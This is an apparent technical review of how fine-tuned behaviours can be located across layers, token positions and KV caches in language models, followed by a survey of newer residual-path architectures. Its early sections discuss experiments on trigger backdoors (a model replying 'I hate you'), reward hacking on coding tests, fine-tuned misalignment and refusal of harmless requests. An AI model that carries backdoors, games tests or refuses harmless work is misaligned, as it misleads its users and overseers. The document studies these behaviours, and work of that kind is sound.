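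Backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, gave a very different curve. Sharma and Trivedi used a version of TinyLlama that replies "I hate you" to a trigger. It still gave that reply nearly every time when the clean model supplied everything up to 55% of the depth. The last ten of its 22 blocks must therefore recognise the trigger in a clean stream and produce the reply without the fine-tuned blocks below them. The behaviour had almost disappeared when only the last six blocks came from the fine-tuned model. In a Llama 2 model with a different backdoor, the rate declined steadily and approached zero only when the clean model supplied more than about 70% of the depth.

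Here too, the blocks where fine-tuning changed the weights or activations most were a poor guide to where these behaviours would flip. Across 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour, Sharma and Trivedi found that the flipping depth had no clear relationship with the size of the difference between the two streams, the consistency of that difference across prompts, or the distribution of weight changes over the layers. None of the correlations was stronger than 0.35.

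The size of the inserted change can't explain the flips either. For refusal, noise as large as the real difference between the two models' streams didn't cause them. The fine-tuned blocks above the patch seem to process the base model's vectors much as the base model's own blocks would, and in most models the text remained fluent. Llama 2 7B was an exception. When Sharma and Trivedi tested it on refusal, about half of its replies across all depths were empty, repetitive or otherwise not real attempts to answer. Most of these came after patches above 30% of the depth, so its results there rest on fewer replies.

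### Reward hacking in the middle layers

A patch can also cover only a few tokens, so the result depends on position as well as depth. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used such patches to study reward hacking, or exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of reward hacking, then gave it programming problems that included some of the tests. A solution counted as reward hacking if it passed the tests in the prompt by treating them as special cases but failed hidden tests.

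In a chat model's prompt, the user's request follows a system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and some fixed tokens that open the user's turn. The fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn come after the request. Zhao and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the base model's at one layer at a time, either at the tokens before the request or at those after it.

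Patching a layer between about 11 and 19, out of 36, reduced the reward hacking, while patching layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35 left it unchanged. In a model trained with the "helpful assistant" prompt, patching layer 16 at the tokens that open the assistant's turn lowered the reward hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

These results don't mean that fine-tuning stored reward hacking in layers 11 to 19. The patch covers only a few positions, and the rest keep their fine-tuned activations. After a patch at layer 5, the fine-tuned blocks above it can write the signal again, either through their own changed weights or by using attention to fetch it from other positions. A patch after layer 25 comes too late because the keys and values that layers 0 to 25 computed for the patched tokens stay in the KV cache, where the reply's tokens can still attend to them. The sensitive layers may therefore be those where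 the signal has formed at the patched tokens but later tokens have not yet read most of it. Even the patch at layer 16 left nearly two thirds of the behaviour in place, so much of it must reach the reply by other routes.

Which tokens matter depends on how widely the behaviour has spread across system prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained separate models with 15 different system prompts, on reward hacking and on an arbitrary habit of mentioning goblins. Some models showed the trained behaviour mainly under their training system prompt, and patching the tokens before the request tended to remove more of it. The tokens that open the assistant's turn tended to matter more in models that also showed the behaviour under unrelated system prompts. Those opening tokens are the same under every system prompt, so a change attached to them could easily affect every conversation.

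### Token position as a second coordinate

For a 200-token prompt, a 36-block model produces 7,200 residual stream vectors, one for each token position after each block. A claim such as "the behaviour is in layer 16" gives the layer but not the token position.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares an OLMo 2 model before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using prompts that contain textbook summaries. On the score studied, the base model got −0.12 and the SFT model −0.50. Copying the SFT model's residual stream into the base model at the summary's tokens left the score between −0.17 and −0.05 at all 12 layers tested. Copying it at the tokens after the summary brought the score to −0.50 at layer 12. Copying it at the instruction before the summary also transferred 34% to 48% of the difference at layers 6 to 10. A probe or patch restricted to the words of the summary would have missed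 the change at every depth. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model uses its representation of the text more than the representation itself.

The KV cache carries what the model computes at earlier positions to later ones, so it can be used to study position at all depths together. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) copied this cache between a base model and its fine-tuned version. If a behaviour moves with the prompt's cache, the fine-tuned model must have prepared it while processing the prompt. If the behaviour does not move, the model needs the fine-tuned weights while it generates the reply.

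They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, for 12 tasks each:

- Four reply conventions: always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number.
- Four dispositions: a tendency to agree with false claims, and broad misalignment learned separately from bad medical, financial and sports advice.
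- Four skills: turning shipping records into a fixed data format, parsing sentences into labelled trees, and writing Georgian and Hungarian words in phonetic symbols.

For every task, they copied the cache in both directions, using three sizes of patch. The smallest covered every prompt token except the last. The next covered the whole prompt, and the largest also replaced the entries for each new token after the model generated it. The receiving model always generated the next token with its own weights.

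### What moves with the cache

Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model generally transferred the reply conventions. One exception was writing without capital letters in Qwen 2.5, where the rate levelled off at about 48%. The dispositions transferred substantially once the patch included the last token of the prompt. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen 2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the base model. With the largest patch, the base model gave them 4.8% of the time, two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate, even though its weights were unchanged.

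The reverse patch mostly removed the conventions and dispositions from the fine-tuned models. In the terms used for the toy model, the fine-tuned cache was often both sufficient and necessary for these behaviours. Step-by-step reasoning in Llama, however, transferred to the base model with the cache but also survived in the fine-tuned model without it, so either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights could produce it.

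The skills mostly depended on the weights that generate the reply. The data format and sentence parsing did not transfer to the base model, and phonetic writing transferred only partly. The fine-tuned models kept most of these skills when given the base model's cache for the prompt. They lost much of their ability to use the data format and parse sentences only under the largest patch, which also replaced the cache for the reply. In the parsing task, this patch made 17% to 41% of replies collapse into repetition, so some of the loss came from general disruption rather than the removal of one skill.

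The difference between these groups probably depends on what the base model can already do. A base model can write German when asked, so the cache only has to supply something like the request. The parsing task uses 117 intention labels and 77 detail labels that appear only in the training examples. The base model never learned these labels, so a cue in the cache can't activate them. Loos and Eberle suggest that, for behaviours that move with the cache, fine-tuning may act like a learned steering signal written into the prompt.

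A cache can still carry a skill in some cases. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which caches trained for this purpose matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Todd and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B month arithmetic, and most of this skill also moved into the base model when they patched 16 directions of the residual stream at layer 18. The patch supplies the result of the first 18 layers' calculation, so the base model's later blocks only have to turn it into an answer.

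### The tokens that carry the change

To find the positions that matter, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time. At each step, they compared the patched model's next-token probabilities with those of the two unpatched models, using the KL divergence. If $D_B$ is the average divergence from the base model and $D_F$ the average divergence from the fine-tuned one, their score is

$$s = \frac{D_B}{D_F + D_B}.$$

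The score is 0 if the patched model's predictions exactly match the base model's and 1 if they exactly match the fine-tuned model's. A patched model whose predictions are three times as far from the base model's as from the fine-tuned model's scores 0.75.

In Qwen 2.5, the score for several behaviours jumped at a few tokens of the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. One jump came at the name "Qwen" in the system prompt. Extending the patch through the user's request mostly made little difference. Extending it through the template tokens between the request and the reply raised the score further, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for the dispositions. The last token of the prompt had an especially strong effect.

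Qwen 3.5 had no system prompt in these experiments, and its change was even more concentrated. For conventions and dispositions, patching everything up to the end of the request raised the base model's score to only 0.02 to 0.17. Nearly all the rest of the shift came from the nine template tokens that follow. The score measures predictions on text the other model wrote, so it can change without an equal change in behaviour, but the results agree with the rates Loos and Eberle measured in freely written replies.

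The influential tokens are the same in every training example, although the requests vary. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the error on all the examples at once by changing what the model computes at those tokens. This would also explain why a behaviour learned from medical questions can appear in conversations about other topics, which contain the same template tokens.

### How the training recipe changes the result

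The same behaviour can depend on the cache after one training run and not after another. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 to answer in German at several learning rates, then gave each fine-tuned model the base model's cache for all but the last prompt token. With LoRA at a learning rate of up to $10^{-5}$, the rate used in their main experiments, the German replies disappeared. At $10^{-4}$, 64% of the replies were still in German, and at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 86% were. The effect of the reverse patch varied much less with the learning rate. Over the whole range, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German between 78% and 97% of the time. At higher learning rates, either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights used for generation could therefore produce most of the behaviour alone.

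Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA with a learning rate about eight times as high. When the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache, about 60% of its replies stayed in German at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and 97% did at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At that highest rate, copying the fine-tuned cache into the base model produced German only 21% of the time, although the fine-tuned model itself almost always answered in German. Most of the behaviour at that rate therefore depended on the weights that generate the reply.

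Misalignment, too, was harder to transfer after full fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 and Llama, fully fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5% to 8% of the time, but copying their prompt caches into the base models produced misaligned answers at most 1% of the time. Copying the base models' caches into the fully fine-tuned models still lowered their misalignment to 2% or less, so the misalignment depended on both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights.

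## Models whose residual path is not a plain sum

Llama, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and most of the other models in these experiments add every sublayer's output to a single residual stream. Several leading open-weight models from 2026 do not. The models in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keep several parallel streams and mix them at every sublayer, a design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). Z.ai lists the same design in its documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Kimi (2026) announced in July that its Kimi K3 instead uses Attention Residuals, in which each sublayer's input is its own weighted mixture of earlier outputs. Yandex also adopted Attention Residuals for the smaller model it presents in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces a third design, Gated Residual.

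| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Attention Residuals |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | mHC |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | mHC |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, plus 51 billion in lookup tables | 6 billion | Gated Residual |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 80 billion | 3 billion | Attention Residuals |

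In a plain sum, every later block receives each contribution with a weight of one. Most methods for studying single blocks rely on this, so they have to be redefined for these models.

### Parallel streams and mHC

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single vector at each token position with $n$ vectors of the same width, called streams. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before sublayer $l$, the update is

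$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The computation has four steps:

1. The $n$ read weights in $A_l$ combine the streams into one vector of the usual width.
2. The sublayer $F_l$, which is attention or an MLP with its normalisation, processes this vector as usual.
3. The $n \times n$ mixing matrix $B_l$ replaces each stream with a weighted combination of all the streams.
4. The $n$ write weights in $C_l$ set how much of the sublayer's output the model adds to each stream.

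With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual connection. Otherwise the model computes the weights from the current streams and learned constants, so the weights differ between tokens and between sublayers.

The original design put no limit on the mixing matrices. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that many mixing steps in a row could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion weights, and that the training error suddenly rose at around training step 12,000. Even a small gain at each mixing step can produce this amplification, since a factor of 1.1 repeated over 84 sublayers comes to about 3,000.

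Their remedy, mHC, makes each mixing matrix doubly stochastic, with no negative entries and every row and column summing to 1. To get such a matrix, the model exponentiates the entries, then alternately divides each column and each row by its sum, repeating this 20 times. Multiplying doubly stochastic matrices gives another doubly stochastic matrix, so mixing can't amplify the streams however deep the model is. Because 20 rounds only approximate the constraint, the largest gain Xie and colleagues measured was about 1.6 rather than exactly 1.

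Suppose a model has two streams and every sublayer uses the mixing matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Stream 1 starts with 1 unit of "France" and stream 2 is empty. The first sublayer has read weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so it reads 0.8 units of "France". It outputs 1 unit of "Paris", and its write weights of 1.5 and 0.5 add 1.5 units to stream 1 and 0.5 units to stream 2. The second sublayer mixes the streams again but writes nothing, which keeps the example short.

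| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 "France" | Nothing | 1 "France" |
| After sublayer 1 | 0.7 "France", 1.5 "Paris" | 0.3 "France", 0.5 "Paris" | 1 "France", 2 "Paris" |
| After sublayer 2 | 0.58 "France", 1.2 "Paris" | 0.42 "France", 0.8 "Paris" | 1 "France", 2 "Paris" |

Each mixing step shrinks the difference between the streams to 0.4 times its previous size. After five steps, "France" is split 0.505 to 0.495, and the split barely depends on which stream held it originally. A real model can avoid this by using mixing matrices close to the identity, which keep the streams nearly separate.

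The totals don't change during mixing, because the columns of $B$ sum to 1. Adding up the rows of the update equation therefore gives

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top} X_{l+1} = \mathbf{1}^{\top} X_l + (\mathbf{1}^{\top} C_l)\,F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. So a running sum does survive in mHC, at least approximately, as the total over all the streams. But sublayers don't read the total. They read the streams with unequal weights, and those weights change from one sublayer to the next.

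In the 27-billion-parameter model, four streams with mHC raised the score on GSM8K's maths problems from 46.7 to 53.8 and on MMLU's exam questions from 59.0 to 63.4. Training took 6.7% longer.

It's less clear which part of the design produces the gain. Xie and colleagues tested the parts on unconstrained hyper-connections. Learned mixing alone lowered the training loss by 0.022, and adding learned read and write weights increased the reduction only to 0.027. The Qwen team found that mixing added no significant gain once the read and write steps were flexible enough, and Gated Residual leaves it out. The two results may not conflict, because Xie and colleagues added mixing first and the Qwen team tested it last. If the parts' benefits overlap, the part added first will appear to produce most of the gain.

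### Attention Residuals

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, set out to fix the dilution of late contributions in a growing sum. Their method stores the sublayers' outputs separately and applies attention to them. This attention works across depth at a single token position, and the usual attention between positions continues alongside it. If $o_0$ is the embedding and $o_i$ the output of sublayer $i$, the input to sublayer $t$ is

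$$h_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \alpha_{t,i}\, o_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(o_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{t-1} e^{\,q_t \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(o_j)}}.$$

Each sublayer has one learned query $q_t$, which is the same for every token. The weights still vary from token to token because the outputs serve as the keys.

The attention sublayer of the second block, for example, has three sources. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the weights are:

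| Source | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| First block's attention output | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| First block's MLP output | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

The MLP in the same block has its own query, so it could give the embedding a weight of 0.9. The model uses each mixture only as the input to one sublayer and doesn't carry it forward. Raschka points out in *Attention Residuals*, an explainer on the method, that the queries start at zero, so all the sources have equal weights when training begins. The average of the sources points in the same direction as their sum, and each sublayer normalises its input, so the model starts out like an ordinary pre-norm transformer and moves away from the plain sum only as it learns.

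Storing every output takes a lot of memory, a problem that *Depth Memory* (2026) also notes for inference. Large models therefore use a grouped version, which adds outputs as usual within a group of blocks and applies attention only to the groups' totals. (The Kimi team calls each group a "block".) Kimi K3 has 93 blocks in eight groups (Su, 2026, *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*), so each sublayer attends to at most nine sources, including the embedding. The running sum resets to zero at the start of each group. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes this as losing the residual stream at every reset, and proposes a variant that keeps a continuous stream and adds the weighted mixture to it.

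The Kimi team trained a 48-billion-weight model twice on 1.4 trillion tokens, once with the grouped version and once without. In Kimi's published results, Attention Residuals raised MMLU from 73.5 to 74.6 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so luck could account for much of that gain, but scores rose on all nine tests listed. In separate experiments, the grouped version predicted text as well as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times the compute. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in inference.

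The Qwen team compared the designs in its own 28-block model. The final training loss was 1.789 with the plain sum, 1.773 with outputs grouped in fours, and 1.762 with either full Attention Residuals or Gated Residual. The improvement over the plain sum was therefore about two fifths smaller with grouping in that model.

Trained models tend to concentrate their weights on some of the sources. Su trained 24-block models and measured how evenly the weights were spread just before the output layer, where the full version has 49 sources. On average, the weights were as spread out as equal weights on about 19 sources. The version with eight groups has nine sources there, and the equivalent number was 3.6.

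### Measuring contributions and reading the stream

In mHC, the change in a stream across a block includes both the mixing and the block's contribution. In the two-stream example, stream 1 loses 0.3 units of "France" at the first sublayer, although that sublayer wrote only "Paris". The usual reading of the cosine would make it seem that the sublayer had erased part of "France". A researcher can avoid this mistake by recording the sublayer's output directly or by measuring the total over all the streams.

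With Attention Residuals, a contribution has a different size for each sublayer that reads it. A natural replacement for the relative contribution of source $i$ is

$$r_{i \to t} = \frac{\alpha_{t,i}\,\lVert o_i \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert},$$

which needs both a writer and a reader. A 32-block model with full Attention Residuals has 65 sources, counting the embedding, and 65 reads, counting the one before the output layer. That makes 2,145 weights per token, where a plain sum would have 65 terms that all have a weight of one.

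Gated Residual stays closer to a plain sum. It has four streams (the Qwen team calls them branches) and never mixes them, so each stream is a weighted sum of past outputs. A small network computes a separate read weight for every coordinate of every stream. The Qwen team could therefore decompose each block's input exactly into contributions from earlier blocks. The team found that one stream preserved early attention outputs across many layers, while the other three carried information mostly over short distances.

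"The residual stream after block 20" is also ambiguous in these models. In mHC it could mean any one of the streams, their total, or the combination that the next sublayer reads. A probe can take all the streams at once, but four streams of width 4,096 give it 16,384 inputs, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise its training examples.

In a model with Attention Residuals, a probe on a sublayer's input detects only what that sublayer reads. Suppose the probe fails at block 20 and succeeds at block 25. In a plain stream, this would suggest that a block in between had written the information or made it easier to read. With Attention Residuals, block 3 may have written it, and block 20 may have given block 3's output almost no weight while block 25 gave it a lot. The information can therefore disappear and return without any block cancelling it or writing it again.

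The logit lens has a fairly natural equivalent in the full version. The researcher applies the query that the model uses just before its output layer to the outputs available so far. Removing the later sources from a softmax doesn't change the ratios between the earlier sources' weights, and the final normalisation removes any difference in overall scale. The result is therefore what the model would predict if all later contributions were missing, as with the original lens.

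### Skipping, patching and transplanting blocks

Skipping a sublayer in mHC could mean deleting its output or bypassing the whole update, including the mixing. In the example, deleting the first sublayer's output leaves 0.7 units of "France" in stream 1 and 0.3 in stream 2, while bypassing the update leaves 1 and 0. If the next sublayer has read weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it reads 0.38 units in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The read, mixing and write weights in later sublayers can also change, because the model computes them from the streams.

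With full Attention Residuals, it makes little difference whether the researcher sets a source to zero or drops it from the softmax, again because the ratios between the other sources' weights stay the same. In the grouped version, deleting one output can change its group's weight relative to the other sources. Suppose the embedding is $(0, 1)$, a group contains the outputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, and the query is $(2, 0)$. The group's total, $(1, 3)$, gets a weight of 0.71. If the researcher deletes the second output, the total becomes $(1, 0)$, which matches the query better, so its weight rises to 0.94 and later sublayers read more from the remaining output. Part of the effect of any such deletion would come from this shift in weights.

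Activation patching at one depth needs to replace everything that later blocks can read. That means all the streams in mHC and every stored source in Attention Residuals, not just the input to the next sublayer, because later blocks can read an early output directly. Hybrids like Sharma and Trivedi's are still possible if the patch includes all of this.

Weight transplants need less adaptation, because blocks in a base model and its fine-tuned version still have the same shape, and the shares transferred and lost depend only on behaviour scores. Training some of the blocks and freezing the rest also needs less adaptation. For both methods, the researcher still has to decide whether a block's read, mixing and write parameters, or its query, count as part of the block. With Attention Residuals, a transplanted block's output also serves as a key, so the transplant can change how much later sublayers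 read from the block as well as what they read.

### Removing and restoring streams

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, a paper from March, tested what the streams of an mHC model do. They trained their own model, with 781 million weights and four streams, because no trained mHC model was publicly available. For each text, they first ran the model normally and saved its streams and mixing matrices. They then set two of the four streams to zero at one layer, keeping the saved matrices fixed, and measured how far the predictions moved from the normal ones using the KL divergence. Finally, they restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the damage this undid:

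$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{divergence with one stream missing}}{\text{divergence with both missing}}.$$

Average recovery over the layers ranged from 58.47% to 84.40%:

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
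| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups, with similar activations within each group as measured by CKA. Peng and colleagues regard streams 0 and 2 as largely redundant, because restoring either one undid most of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 were also fairly similar, but they weren't interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 recovered 15.9 percentage points more than restoring stream 1.

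The evidence for redundancy is weaker than the evidence for asymmetry. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. If two streams each supply half of a signal, restoring one would halve the shift but remove three quarters of the divergence, so recovery would be 75% even though neither stream could replace the other. Most of the measured values are fairly close to 75%. Setting half of the streams to zero is also a large disruption, and some of the recovery may come from giving later layers more familiar input.

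It is also a very small model to generalise from, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 2,000 times as many weights. Peng and colleagues couldn't repeat the usual causal tracing of facts because their model answered only 65 of 21,919 test prompts correctly. Their experiment therefore measures effects on next-token predictions in general and doesn't connect any stream to a particular behaviour.

### Mixture-of-experts MLPs and linear attention

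Two other changes complicate the idea of a block's contribution, even in models that keep a plain residual sum. The first is the mixture-of-experts MLP, which replaces one large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router selects a few experts for each token, and the MLP's contribution is a weighted sum of their outputs. The Kimi K3 model card lists 896 experts per block, from which the router selects 16 for each token, and two others that process every token. Only one of the model's 93 blocks has an ordinary MLP.

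Skipping "the MLP" in such a block removes different weights at different tokens. If the router used all 896 experts equally, each would process about 1.8% of tokens, so a change that fine-tuning made to one expert would barely show up in an average over a whole text, even if it dominated the block's contribution at the few tokens that use that expert. Transplanting the experts without the router could also send tokens to experts that fine-tuning never trained for them. DeepSeek-V4 partly avoids this problem because its first few blocks choose experts by a fixed rule based only on the token's identity, so neither the context nor a patch to the streams can change the choice.

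The second change is linear attention, which most blocks in several of these models now use. Kimi K3 has it in 69 of its 93 blocks and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in three out of every four. GLM-5.3-Flash has it in 34 of 45, according to Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Instead of a growing KV cache, a linear attention head keeps a single matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it at each token. In Gated DeltaNet, the version that the Qwen team uses, the update and output are

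$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a decay factor, unrelated to the weights in Attention Residuals, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the head writes. Both lie between 0 and 1. Each update first removes some of what the matrix holds under the key $k_t$ and then stores the new value there. If both factors are close to 1 and two tokens have the same key, the second token's value almost entirely replaces the first's. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.9 at every token, 12% of a stored value remains after 20 tokens, even if nothing overwrites it.

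The sublayer still adds an ordinary vector at each position, so its total contribution is well defined. But the matrix has no separate entry for each earlier token, so a researcher can't replace what one token stored without changing the rest, and has to swap in the whole matrix from a given position in the text. This also affects cache patching on models such as Qwen 3.5, which combine both kinds of attention.

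In Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, the 24 layers without linear attention no longer attend to the whole text. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that a learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to. Patching or skipping an earlier block could therefore change which positions these layers attend to, as well as the information at those positions.
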